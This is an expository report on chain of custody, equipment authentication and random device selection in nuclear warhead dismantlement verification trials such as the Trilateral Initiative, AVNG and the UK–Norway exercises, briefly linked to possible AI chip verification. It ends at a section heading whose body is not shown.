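# Chain of custody and joint sealing in nuclear warhead dismantlement trials, and their use for AI chip verification

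## What has to be kept under custody, and the programmes that tried it

When a state promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, other states want evidence that it has done so. Supplying that evidence is called warhead dismantlement verification. It is difficult mainly because the most convincing evidence, a look inside the warhead, is also what the owner can least allow. No treaty has yet put such verification into practice. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), explains that the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only through agreed counting rules. Since the mid-1990s, though, governments and weapons laboratories have worked on procedures for verifying dismantlement and rehearsed many of them. Their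 experience is also relevant to proposed agreements about artificial intelligence, because a state that let foreigners check the chips in its data centres would similarly have to prove something about a machine while keeping the machine's contents private.

### A closed container and two wary parties

Suppose the host, meaning the state whose warheads and sites are under inspection, declares that a bolted container in a secure building holds a warhead, which its technicians will dismantle later in the week. The inspectors, who come from another state or an international body, may not look inside. They can measure radiation through the container wall, since plutonium and highly enriched uranium both emit neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. But each side has reason to distrust a detector supplied by the other. The host's detector might give a positive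 result for anything placed in front of it, and the inspectors' detector might record more than the agreed measurement, perhaps enough to work out part of the warhead's design.

Suppose the two sides settle that, and the detector gives a positive result on Monday. If dismantling starts on Thursday, the host has three days to swap the warhead for a dummy, so the object needs custody from the moment of measurement. (The field calls it a treaty accountable item, meaning an object that the agreement requires the parties to track.) The detector needs custody too, because it may sit on the host's site between visits, where somebody could alter it after a careful check.

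The records also need to be kept under custody, though they are easier to overlook than the object or the equipment. Inspectors check a seal by comparing it with a photograph or reading from the day they applied it, so if the host could change that reference, an intact seal would prove nothing. The host worries about these files too, because they leave the site with the inspectors and the background of a photograph may show something secret. Much of what the programmes developed was meant to keep the object, the equipment and the records in view of both sides.

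Managed access is the host's set of rules for letting inspectors into a sensitive place. The host escorts inspectors along agreed routes and covers machinery they don't need to see. Mayhew and colleagues point out that arms control inspection protocols forbid whatever the parties have not expressly allowed, which reverses the usual presumption.

An information barrier limits what inspectors learn from measurements, much as managed access limits what they see in buildings. It takes the full radiation reading inside a closed unit and shows the inspectors only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. The parties still have to agree on what should produce a green light, which is difficult. One approach checks the object's attributes against ranges of values. If the range is narrow, a green light reveals something about the design, but if it is wide, a host could more easily pass off other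 radioactive material as a warhead. The alternative is a radiation template, a stored signature of one item against which the inspectors compare the others. This shows only whether the items match, which protects the design better, but somebody has to establish that the item used to make the template was a real warhead.

Custody can show that the object in a container on Thursday is the one that was there on Monday, but it cannot show whether that object was genuine to begin with. This is the initialisation problem, and some proposals leave it unsolved. Mayhew and colleagues describe the Warhead Passport system, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which would follow declared warheads through deployment, transport, storage and maintenance without measuring what is in them. It would show that a set of declared objects never left the designated sites. Its proponents rely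 on deterrence to prevent fakes, arguing that other states already know a good deal about where the warheads are, and that a host would need an enormous effort to stage a false picture consistent with that knowledge.

Chain of custody is the unbroken record of where an object has been, with proof that nobody swapped or altered it on the way. Continuity of knowledge is the inspectors' justified belief that nothing relevant happened to the object while they were not looking. The record usually supports the belief, but inspectors can have one without the other. If a camera fails for an hour while the seal on the container stays intact, the record has a gap, but the inspectors may reasonably conclude that they still have continuity of knowledge. Inspectors can also lose continuity of knowledge when every form is correctly signed, if they learn something that makes them doubt the camera.

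South Africa dismantled its weapons programme voluntarily, without a chain of custody or joint sealing, and only afterwards had to convince others that its account was complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, had to reconstruct the programme's history, and South Africa granted it access "any time, anywhere" to do so. That worked for a state giving up its whole arsenal, but a state that means to keep some of its warheads is very unlikely to offer the same access. This is a large part of the case for custody during dismantling.

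Inspectors can tolerate less doubt as fewer warheads remain. Mayhew and colleagues observe that cheating on 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than cheating on 10 percent of 100, and that once all states have disarmed, one or two hidden warheads may have strategic consequences. A chain of custody that is adequate for the first round of cuts may therefore be inadequate for the last.

### Why a host may not simply show the warhead

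Even a host inclined to be open would face legal limits. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and everybody else. In Article I the five undertake not to help any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, and in Article II the others undertake not to seek or receive such help. A Norwegian inspector who saw the inside of a British warhead would learn something about how to build one, so the visit could put both governments in breach, even if its purpose was good. Article VI commits the parties to pursue disarmament, which gives them a reason to want inspections, but Articles I and II limit what an inspector may see.

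The same limit applies to international inspectors. In a joint statement (IAEA, 2001), the agency's Director General and the American and Russian ministers responsible for nuclear matters accepted that the agency had to reach "credible and independent conclusions", and that each state had to keep it from learning anything about the design or manufacture of weapons. IAEA inspectors normally check a state's declaration of what a container holds, but neither the United States nor Russia could lawfully make a full declaration for plutonium still in the shape of a weapon part.

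Two nuclear-weapon states can share more with each other, because the ban on assistance in Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty concerns states without the weapons, though their own secrecy laws still apply. When a non-nuclear state takes part, the organisers need a surrogate warhead, and they have usually needed an invented country as well. For the visits in Norway in 2008 and 2009, the British and Norwegian teams swapped roles, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host and British specialists as the inspectors. Because the warhead was a mock-up, the swap put no real secrets at risk, and it let each side learn what the other's job was like.

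The stand-ins limit what the exercises can prove. A mock warhead is good enough for testing whether people follow the sealing procedure, how long it takes, and what happens when a form does not match a serial number. It provides little evidence about how well a radiation measurement would work on a real weapon, where the surrounding materials weaken and distort the signal reaching the detector. The exercises also cannot show whether a host with a real secret would be as accommodating as the person playing one.

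### From Vienna to RAF Honington

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to place plutonium released from the two countries' weapons programmes under permanent IAEA inspection, including plutonium still in classified shapes. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) summarises a seminar by Thomas Shea and Laura Rockwood, two of the IAEA officials who worked on the initiative, and describes the planned sequence. Inspectors would first verify a few attributes of each item from behind an information barrier. They would then seal the item, monitor it in storage, follow it to a conversion plant and verify it again. The host would convert it to an unclassified form out of the inspectors' sight, and the inspectors would check the product. The chain of custody therefore had to keep the first measurement valid through months or years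 of storage. The 2001 joint statement gives the purpose of the planned storage monitoring system as continuity of knowledge.

By then, American laboratories had demonstrated a prototype of the measuring system, the parties were drafting a model agreement, and they had sites in mind: the Mayak store in Russia, and Savannah River and a plant at Lynchburg in the United States. The ministers planned to meet again in September 2002, but by that year's IAEA General Conference new administrations in both countries had decided to end the Initiative. They declared it a success and left each state to negotiate an implementing agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place.

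Accounts differ a little on how much politics contributed to the closure. Shea and Rockwood regard it as a lost opportunity and think the technical difficulties were surmountable. Mayhew and colleagues, including Rockwood, cite the loss of political momentum, but also note that the parties had not resolved how inspectors could authenticate the equipment or what would count as irreversible. Shea himself said at the seminar that authentication was unresolved. Politics probably ended the Initiative while a serious technical problem was still open, so nobody can say whether the parties would have solved it. The files do not show that a system was ready for use.

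The next programme, the UK–Norway Initiative, used no real weapon material but provided a good deal of practical experience. From 2007 to 2015, by Mayhew and colleagues' dating, the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, worked through dismantlement procedures together. A timeline by AWE (2016), the British warhead establishment, lists simulated visits in Norway in 2008 and 2009, a managed access exercise in the United Kingdom in 2010, and research exercises on trust and confidence from 2013 to 2015. The two countries also worked jointly on an information barrier and ways to authenticate hardware and software.

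Britain was meanwhile working separately with the United States, where the NPT was less of an obstacle. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers that collaboration from 2000 to 2015, including managed access exercises and joint measurements. The report's largest custody-related entry is a monitored dismantlement exercise with American monitors on site, which AWE's timeline places in the United Kingdom in 2010 and 2011.

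These two lines of work came together in 2015, when the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes the partnership's first joint undertaking as a role-playing simulation in the field. After two years of preparation, the four countries held it in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England. ExchangeMonitor reported it the following month in *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017).

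The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), founded in December 2014, is much larger and much less hands-on. *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a 2024 paper by Switzerland and the United States for the NPT's members, counts 30 countries and the European Union as partners. In its first phase the partnership produced a 14-step model of warhead dismantlement. The European Leadership Network's *IPNDV in the context of the upcoming NPT RevCon* lists five exercises and demonstrations from the second phase, when the partnership moved to practice. One dealt with chain of custody for notional warhead materials during and after dismantlement. In another, NuDiVe, Germany and France tested whether inspectors could be sure that nobody diverted material during a simulated dismantlement, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American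 non-profit organisation).

For the third phase, the partners invented a country, Ipindovia, with 500 warheads. One working group planned how to verify the arsenal's reduction to zero, and another how to verify that it stayed at 500. The difference matters for custody because a state that keeps its arsenal continues to move and service warheads, and inspectors have to keep track of them as it does.

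| Programme | Parties | Object or surrogate | Stage covered | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | United States, Russia, IAEA | Plutonium from weapons, some in classified shapes | After dismantlement: storage and conversion | Negotiation and equipment development |
| UK–Norway Initiative, 2007–2015 | United Kingdom, Norway | Mock warhead | Site visits and monitored dismantlement | Field exercises and equipment development |
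| US–UK monitored dismantlement exercise, 2010–2011 | United States, United Kingdom | Exercise item, under no treaty | Dismantlement | Field exercise |
| Quad, from 2015 | United Kingdom, United States, Norway, Sweden | Simulated weapon scenario | Weapons storage base (LETTERPRESS) | Field exercise |
| IPNDV, from December 2014 | 30 countries and the European Union | Notional materials, simulated warhead, invented state | All 14 steps on paper, selected steps in practice | Concepts, exercises and technology demonstrations |

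The membership of the programmes in the table is less encouraging than their activity. Only the Trilateral Initiative included rival states, and it closed before any inspector applied its procedures to declared stocks. Every field exercise took place among friendly governments. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to IPNDV, while China and Russia attended its first phase (2015–2017) as observers and did not continue, according to Hiroshima for Peace. However, AWE held an exchange with its Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, in 2014.

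The United States and Russia, though rivals, managed a limited form of custody in the Megatons to Megawatts programme, which began in 1993. American monitors followed Russian weapons-grade uranium as it became reactor fuel, relying partly on chain-of-custody documents. But the uranium was going to a commercial customer, and the monitors did not have to track an intact warhead.

### Where the programmes stood in 2025 and 2026

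Of the two programmes that might still be active, IPNDV has the clearer plans. According to the Swiss–American paper of 2024, the third phase would end in 2025 and the partners were "looking to launch phase IV in early 2026". It is unclear whether the fourth phase has begun. The paper also called on the 2026 NPT Review Conference to endorse further work on verification. The conference ended in May 2026 without agreeing a final declaration, so it did not endorse that work in an agreed text (UN News, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

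The Quad described its purpose the year after LETTERPRESS, when it offered other states practical experience, a realistic place to try out monitoring technology, and model strategies for future treaties. No public statement from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow up on that offer, and Mayhew and colleagues give the partnership's dates as 2015 to 2019.

The next step may come through the United Nations, where the General Assembly began setting up a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on nuclear disarmament verification in 2024. Mayhew and colleagues expect the group to start work in 2027. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals has expired and nothing has replaced it, so the group will have no current agreement to support.

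## Agreeing who supplies and checks the equipment

Before inspectors can measure anything, they and the host have to agree which instruments to use, who will make them, and who may examine them beforehand. Authentication is the inspectors' check that a device is what the parties agreed and gives true readings. Certification is the host's check that the device is safe to use on its site and cannot collect or leak secrets. Both concerns continue after the initial check. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which published the joint US–UK report, defines authentication to include confirming that nobody has altered, removed or replaced the equipment.

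Each side's check of the equipment can undo the other's. Suppose the inspectors take a detector apart, compare every board with the drawings, and put it back together satisfied. The host will want to check it again before allowing it near a warhead, because foreigners have just spent a day with it. Once the host has done that in private, the inspectors can no longer be sure that the detector matches the drawings. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, observe that either check is fairly straightforward on its own. Doing both is difficult because each side wants the last private inspection.

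An information barrier makes authentication even harder. IAEA inspectors usually judge whether an instrument is working by looking at what it records, but here the raw reading must stay secret. They can still put known sources in front of the device and check whether the right light comes on. Geelhood (2001), in guidelines on designing equipment for authentication, warns that such functional testing is not enough alone, since someone could build in a hidden feature that changes the result only when it receives an outside signal.

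The two sides also start from unequal positions. The host wants total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspectors have to settle for what the definitions call "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think two things even this out. Most arms control treaties are reciprocal, so each host will later be an inspector and has a reason not to be difficult. Either side can also veto the design. Reciprocity helps less when the inspectors come from a country without warheads or from an international body, since they will never be hosts, but they would still have the veto.

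### Host, inspectors, both or neither

If the host supplies the equipment, it can design it to meet its own safety and secrecy rules from the start. The host side designed, built and certified an American attribute-measuring system shown to Russian experts in 2000, and the other side was then given a chance to authenticate it. MacArthur and colleagues describe such opportunities as often very constrained. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, Luke (2010) assumes that the host will provide the equipment even when both sides have designed it, because nuclear sites have their own safety, health and security requirements that no treaty partner can waive.

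In civilian nuclear inspections, the IAEA normally brings instruments that it has built and authenticated, and the host then examines them. This arrangement suits weapon material much less well. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible*, a paper on the lessons of the Trilateral Initiative, if the IAEA had supplied the detectors, the United States and Russia would each have examined them by undisclosed methods. If they accepted a device, the IAEA would have had to check again that nobody had tampered with it. If they rejected one, they might not have told the IAEA why, or even returned it.

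New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired this year, used a limited version of the same thing. A host could partly disassemble the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and the equipment stayed in a host-controlled store between uses. The parties could accept this because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object on a delivery system was not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated it largely by checking that it worked. Measuring a real warhead would require much more from both sides.

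Buying from a neutral third party would avoid relying on a device that either side had made. Both sides would still have to examine it, however, which would reopen the argument about who gets the last look, and each might suspect that the other had already influenced the supplier. None of the programmes described here bought a complete system from a third party, although AVNG contained ordinary commercial modules. Commercial parts are well documented and easy to replace, while custom parts can leave out unneeded functions. American and British specialists discussed the choice between commercial and custom parts at a workshop in 2007 and found it more complicated than the earlier, rather polarised debate had suggested.

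In joint design, the two sides write the specification together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. They want many of the same things. MacArthur and colleagues began with fourteen design principles, such as simplicity, modularity and complete documentation, and judged that ten served both sides, two mattered only to the host and two only to the inspectors. Neither side will accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any part or procedure that one of them does not fully understand.

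| Who supplies the device | In favour | Against | Where tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fits the site's safety and secrecy rules from the start | Inspectors may get little access to a device the host made | American demonstration system, 2000 |
| Inspectors | Inspectors know every part | Host may examine it by secret methods, refuse it or keep it | Most IAEA inspections; New START neutron counters |
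| Both, from a joint design | Neither side faces an unfamiliar machine | Slow, and somebody still has to build and store each unit | AVNG (in part), UK–Norway barrier, US–UK portal monitor |
| Third party | Neither side made it | Both must still check it, and may distrust the supplier | Commercial modules inside AVNG |

### AVNG: designed together, built by the host

The Trilateral Initiative's working group agreed that all three parties should design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together. The result was AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma rays). American, Russian and IAEA experts had been meeting since December 1997, and by 2001 they had provisionally agreed the technical requirements. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) sets out these requirements.

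The device was to test three attributes of the container's contents: whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass of plutonium was above an agreed threshold. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and weapon designers want little of it, so a low ratio indicates weapons-grade material. A germanium detector picks out the gamma rays characteristic of each isotope, which shows whether plutonium is present and in what ratio. To measure the mass, a second detector counts neutrons that arrive in bunches, as they do when a nucleus splits on its own. Plutonium-240 splits this way far more often than plutonium-239, so the count indicates how much plutonium-240 there is, and the ratio converts that into the total mass of plutonium. The experts left the mass threshold open in 2001, expecting it to differ from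 one stock to another. The version Russia built used two kilograms.

The specification kept the electronics as simple as possible. The computers had no hard drives, their software was on memory that nobody could rewrite, and secret data stayed in memory that went blank without power. If anybody broke in during a secret measurement, a separate security circuit would cut the power, erasing the secret data.

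This bareness made faults hard to diagnose, as American engineers found with two prototypes they demonstrated in 1999 and 2000. Intermittent faults appeared in secure mode and went away in open mode, the only mode that provided diagnostic information. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, over a one-way link, so that the inspectors could be sure the host was only reading the codes and not altering the machine.

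Calibration was also difficult, because inspectors would ideally test an instrument on samples from the stock they are about to verify, and these samples would be secret. The specification therefore allowed only measuring methods that inspectors could calibrate and authenticate on unclassified reference material, even if that material was quite unlike the real items.

That is why AVNG had two modes. In open mode, with a known unclassified source inside, an external monitor showed the full measurements, so observers could see how the machine arrived at its green and red lights. In secure mode they saw only the lights. The inspectors needed some assurance that good behaviour in one mode carried over to the other, and *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) and *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describe how the design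 provided it. Operators could not choose the mode. Optical sensors looked for grooves cut into the containers of unclassified sources, and without the grooves the machine stayed in secure mode. The control computer received the sensor readings, but it could not send anything to the measuring computer, which performed the same operations on every item. If the measuring computer had received the readings, a dishonest builder could have programmed it to be accurate only when somebody was able to check.

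The machine's design was more of a joint effort than its construction. The IAEA took part in the early work, but the Americans and Russians carried on without it after the Initiative closed. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated it. The Russian engineers first tried assembling the control electronics from individual components, with more than a hundred signal lines, but found the result unreliable. They switched to standard industrial modules, each with one documented function, which also made it easier for an outsider to understand each part's purpose.

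The reference sources needed their own chain of custody because the inspectors' confidence would depend heavily on them. Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* how the Mayak plant made four sources of plutonium oxide from spent power-reactor fuel, with masses and isotope ratios on either side of the thresholds. A Russian institute at another site measured the sources, and American specialists confirmed from the data that the results agreed with the certificates. The Russians sealed the sources in containers and shipped them to VNIIEF, where the team verified the seals at the demonstration.

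The demonstration took place at Sarov over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room in an open area, separate from the room that held AVNG. They followed events by telephone in the mornings and watched a continuous video in the afternoons, with Russian experts present to answer questions. To check that the video was neither old nor staged, the observers asked the operators over the telephone to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in that day's video.

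In the tests listed in *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010), the operators measured sources with low and high isotope ratios, and an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The observers once chose which plutonium source came next, and once asked for a calibration run with an empty container, which failed as it should have. On the third day the operators filled in the groove on one container so that the machine would treat its contents as secret, and measured it again in secure mode. They also opened a door during a secure run, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. AVNG gave the right pattern of lights each time and shut down properly when disturbed.

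This was a good result, but a fairly easy test of the thresholds. Kondratov and colleagues list measurements for three of the four plutonium sources, and the missing one would have been the hardest test. Its certified ratio was 0.107 against a threshold of 0.1, and its mass was 2.006 kilograms against a threshold of two. The other sources were well above or below the thresholds.

Authentication had a larger gap. Thron and colleagues list cooperative design, documentation, the two modes, modular parts, tags and seals, random choice of test items, and the checks on the video as what raised the observers' confidence, but they do not list taking a unit apart. The observers had good reason to believe that the design was sound and that the machine on the screen behaved as designed, but they relied on the Russian laboratory's word that the machine contained what the drawings showed. Mayhew adds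 that the IAEA would have had to authenticate AVNG for itself before using it, so a successful demonstration would not have been enough for the third party.

Luke thinks the project showed that adversaries can design a measuring system together, but he acknowledges that it took a lot of effort. The two teams met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and could email each other freely, and he still thinks they should have talked more. The project also ran for so long that many of the people changed. Both sides assumed from the start that all three attributes needed an information barrier, so Russia never had to work out, in front of the Americans, exactly which facts were sensitive and why. A real negotiation might lack that advantage.

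### The UK–Norway information barrier

Britain and Norway had another reason to want a simple machine. The NPT barred British officials from settling a Norwegian doubt by showing the full reading, even privately. AVNG's American observers could not see Russian secrets either, but they were nuclear-weapon specialists.

The two countries agreed on a single design and built two units from it. Each side can compare the units, and any difference needs explaining. An engineer who has built one unit also knows what the other should look like inside. The countries made the device from ordinary modules that could be replaced one at a time, and inspectors who became uneasy about any module could ask the host to swap it. After the measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the data processor.

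The swapping rule avoids the dispute over which side inspects the equipment last. The inspectors do not touch the device before the measurement, so the host's certification remains valid. But a host that wanted to cheat with an altered module could not count on that module staying in place. It would have to alter all the spares too, and the inspectors might examine those afterwards. The strength of this deterrent depends on the number of spares and who has been looking after them, which is why drawing devices at random is so important to the scheme.

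The exception, the data processor, is harder to deal with. It has handled the full radiation reading of a warhead and might still hold some trace of it, so a cautious host will not hand it over. It also turns the reading into a green or red light, so a hidden feature there would be most useful to a cheat. The inspectors can look at the detector, the power supply and the display after use, and will probably find them in order, but their confidence in the processor has to come from the joint design, the second build, or an identical processor that has never been near a warhead. The specifications for AVNG were meant to reduce the problem by having secret data disappear when the power went off, but that helps only if the host is completely sure that it works.

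British and Norwegian practice with the equipment is also limited as evidence. Norway held the exercise on managed access and monitoring in June 2009, and the United Nations (2010) published the two governments' paper on its lessons. The teams did not actually authenticate the equipment, but proceeded as though the inspectors were already satisfied with it. This was a reasonable way to save limited time for other things, but it means the exercise doesn't show whether Norwegian specialists would have been satisfied.

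The American and British teams had taken a similar shortcut in September 2008, when they rehearsed the dismantlement of two warheads at Burghfield, the British assembly plant. According to NNSA, the information barrier was notional, and a physicist from Lawrence Livermore did its job by hand. This was possible because a 1958 agreement lets the two governments exchange classified weapons information. Norway and the IAEA have no such agreement, so for them the barrier has to be a working machine.

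### The US–UK dispute over who may ask for reasons

In the next American–British exercise, the two teams took authentication more seriously and disagreed over it. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), by Danielle Hauck of Los Alamos and Iain Russell of AWE, describes the setting. The United States played a country named Tachonia and the United Kingdom played Avalonia. The two countries negotiated which radiation detectors and which seals, cameras and other custody equipment they would use, and then the procedures for using them. NNSA says the negotiations and preparation took 18 months, with one working group on custody and another on measurement. In November 2011 the American team went to Burghfield as inspectors to monitor the dismantlement of a mock-up that contained real fissile material and simulated explosives.

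The dispute was as much about how the two sides treated each other as about technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell on how it started. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their authentication tasks or their decisions to accept or reject equipment, while the host expected an equal stake in these activities. When the host asked to be involved, the inspectors found the requests "intrusive and controlling". When the inspectors refused, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

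Both teams had reasonable concerns. The host was worried about what Hauck and Russell call "wrongful non-verification", in which a genuine warhead fails the measurement and an honest host is accused of cheating. This could happen if inspectors damaged a detector while checking it or misread their own test results, so a host has good reason to want to see how they handle the equipment. The inspectors' reluctance is also understandable, although the quoted passages do not explain it. An inspector who fully explains what he is looking for, and why he thinks one device is safer than another, also reveals to a dishonest host what he is not checking.

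This happened even though Britain and the United States had been cooperating on these problems for a decade and were both acting under invented names. Teams from rival states would presumably find it harder to explain a rebuff as a misunderstanding. But rivals might also expect less of each other and write more into the rules at the start, and the trouble at Burghfield came mostly from unwritten expectations.

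The two countries then moved towards joint development. NNSA lists the conflict between certification and authentication among the results of the exercise, and records that a second authentication workshop in 2014 strengthened support for designing equipment jointly. The first workshop, in 2009, had mainly compared technologies, several of which turned out to be less useful than the participants had predicted. In 2013 the two countries had already started work on a radiation portal monitor, which detects small quantities of fissile material passing through a doorway. They intended it as both a working detector and a rehearsal of the whole process, with both sides taking part from the first drawings and with certification and authentication built in. The NNSA report covers work up to 2015, when a demonstration in a nuclear weapons facility was still to come.

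Hauck and Russell draw lessons for joint design, access to sensitive facilities, monitoring procedures and the equipment itself, and describe work under way to apply them. The obvious remedy for the dispute would be to negotiate the authentication tasks as carefully as the measurements. The protocol could list what the inspectors may do to a device, which steps the host may watch, and when the inspectors must give a reason for rejecting something. A host could then protect itself against careless handling without learning everything about the inspectors' methods. The parties would still disagree, but they would do so during the negotiations rather than partway through dismantling a warhead.

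### What joint design leaves open

Joint design lets inspectors learn what each part is for, gives them a chance to object to anything opaque, and helps them judge whether the method would distinguish plutonium from an imitation. The host also benefits, because it doesn't have to certify equipment it had no part in designing. These benefits grow as equipment becomes more complex. Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories, describes certification and authentication as a primary challenge for treaty equipment, and expects more complex and custom-built electronics as verification becomes more intrusive.

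But knowing the design does not show that the device delivered to the warhead building matches it. Somebody assembled, shipped and stored that device, usually on the host's territory, and MacArthur and colleagues say it is extremely difficult for inspectors to maintain a chain of custody inside a host's facility. A cheat could have altered the device, or a factory could have substituted another component for one that was out of stock, and an inspector who helped to write the specification would be no better able to notice either change from the outside.

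Testing the unit on site gives inspectors limited assurance, because the host controls the building and any plutonium standard is likely to be the host's. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how inspectors could place a standard in the machine without the host knowing which one it was. One alternative is an electronic pulse generator that imitates the signals from a radiation detector. Inspectors could use it to test the electronics without relying on the host's sources, but it would not test the detectors themselves. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of which on-site tests a host could allow.

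The inspectors can also take an identical unit home and test it however they like. MacArthur and colleagues think that just checking whether it matches the documented design could be very useful. But the inspectors would be examining only the unit they took home, and would have to infer the condition of the one beside the warhead. How far they can trust that inference depends on how they chose the two units and who held them in the meantime.

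## Drawing devices at random and holding them in dual custody

Random selection is the usual way to give inspectors some confidence in a device they are not allowed to open. The host certifies a batch of devices of an agreed type and presents it to the inspectors. They randomly choose some to take to their own laboratory, where they can cut them apart, and others for use at the host's site. The host cannot know in advance which devices will be used on the warhead, so it cannot alter only those. If the devices in the laboratory match the agreed design, the inspectors have some evidence that the ones at the site do too.

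This also avoids the dispute over who inspects the devices last, because the host has certified the whole batch and the inspectors open only the copies they take home. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues point out in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a 2010 Los Alamos paper, that inspectors with enough time and access could completely reverse-engineer the hardware and software in their own building.

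But they also warn that random selection is not a panacea. It spares inspectors short, restricted examinations on the host's territory, but they must instead be sure that neither device has changed since the draw. The warning's authors expect inspectors to find this particularly difficult with a large machine in a host's building, many miles from the border.

In the 2012 proposal by MacArthur and colleagues, the host needs custody of the measuring system from certification until the inspection. The inspectors need custody of that system from the draw until the inspection, and of the copy they take home until it arrives. They need no custody before the draw, even if the batch has spent a year in a host warehouse, because the sample should show whether anybody interfered with it. After the draw, both sides have a reason to watch the same object, so they use dual custody, in which both hold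 or watch it at once and neither is ever alone with it.

Custody is easier if the object is small. MacArthur and colleagues describe a neutron detector made of six separate polyethylene slabs. Inspectors could draw one or two and leave the rest. A slab is much easier to ship home than a whole detector, and spares cost less. They consider size more important than simplicity for authentication, since a complicated part matters less if the inspectors can take it home. But the parts shouldn't be too small, because people lose track of small things during a draw.

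The inspectors also have to decide when to examine their sample. If they do it after the visit, they may discover an altered device only once the warhead is in pieces, so the draw would deter cheating without preventing it. If they examine the sample first, the devices for use have to be stored in the meantime, probably on the host's territory and for weeks, and the inspectors have to rely on dual custody to prevent tampering.

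### How much a draw can tell

Suppose a batch contains N devices, the host has altered k of them, and the inspectors examine n. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n devices out of N, and a random draw makes them all equally likely. C(N−k, n) of these choices contain only unaltered devices. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is therefore:

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

If two devices in a batch of 20 have been altered, inspectors who examine five at random have about a 45% chance of drawing at least one of them, because 8,568 of the 15,504 possible samples include neither. Examining ten raises the chance to about 76%. To get above 95%, they would have to examine 16.

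The host's chance of cheating successfully is lower than these figures suggest, because an altered device helps the host only if it is the one in use and the examination finds nothing. If the inspectors draw a single device for use, the chance of both is (k/N) × C(N−k, n) / C(N−1, n), which is about 7% for two altered devices and a sample of five.

| Altered devices in a batch of 20 | Sample of 5 includes one | Sample of 10 includes one | Altered device in use, clean sample of 5 | Altered device in use, clean sample of 10 |
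|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 89% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | 6.5% | 0.8% |

With a sample of five devices, the host does best by altering three, which gives it an 8% chance of success and a 60% chance that the inspectors take home evidence of the alteration. A state would accept those odds only if it valued the result very highly, particularly if the treaty treats an altered device as a serious violation.

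The odds are worse for the inspectors when they use many devices at once, as they do with seals. If they examine five seals from the batch and use another five, the chance that the sample is clean but at least one of two altered seals ends up in use rises to about 32%. So a sample large enough for a detector may be too small for seals. But inspections usually repeat, and a host that altered two devices in every new batch of 20 would face the 45% risk of being caught each time, or about 91% over four visits.

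All of this assumes a random draw. If the host's staff hand over the devices, or the inspectors tend to take whatever is on top, the host could guess where to put the altered ones so that they aren't drawn. Numbering the devices and rolling dice in front of both teams would probably be enough to prevent this.

The 45% figure also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered device it examines. If it notices only half of them, the figure falls to about 24%. A mistake in the agreed design would be even harder to catch this way, because every unit would contain it and match the drawings. The host's beliefs about the laboratory also matter. MacArthur and colleagues tie the benefit of random selection to the inspectors' ability, "or perceived ability", to examine a device completely.

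Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody swaps the chosen devices after the draw. If the host can do that, the inspectors may end up examining a different device from the one they drew. The inspectors can do a lot to secure the first two assumptions themselves, by insisting on dice and running a good laboratory, but this one depends on what happens inside the host's site. When Britain and Norway tried a draw, this was the part that went wrong.

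### The December 2010 exercise

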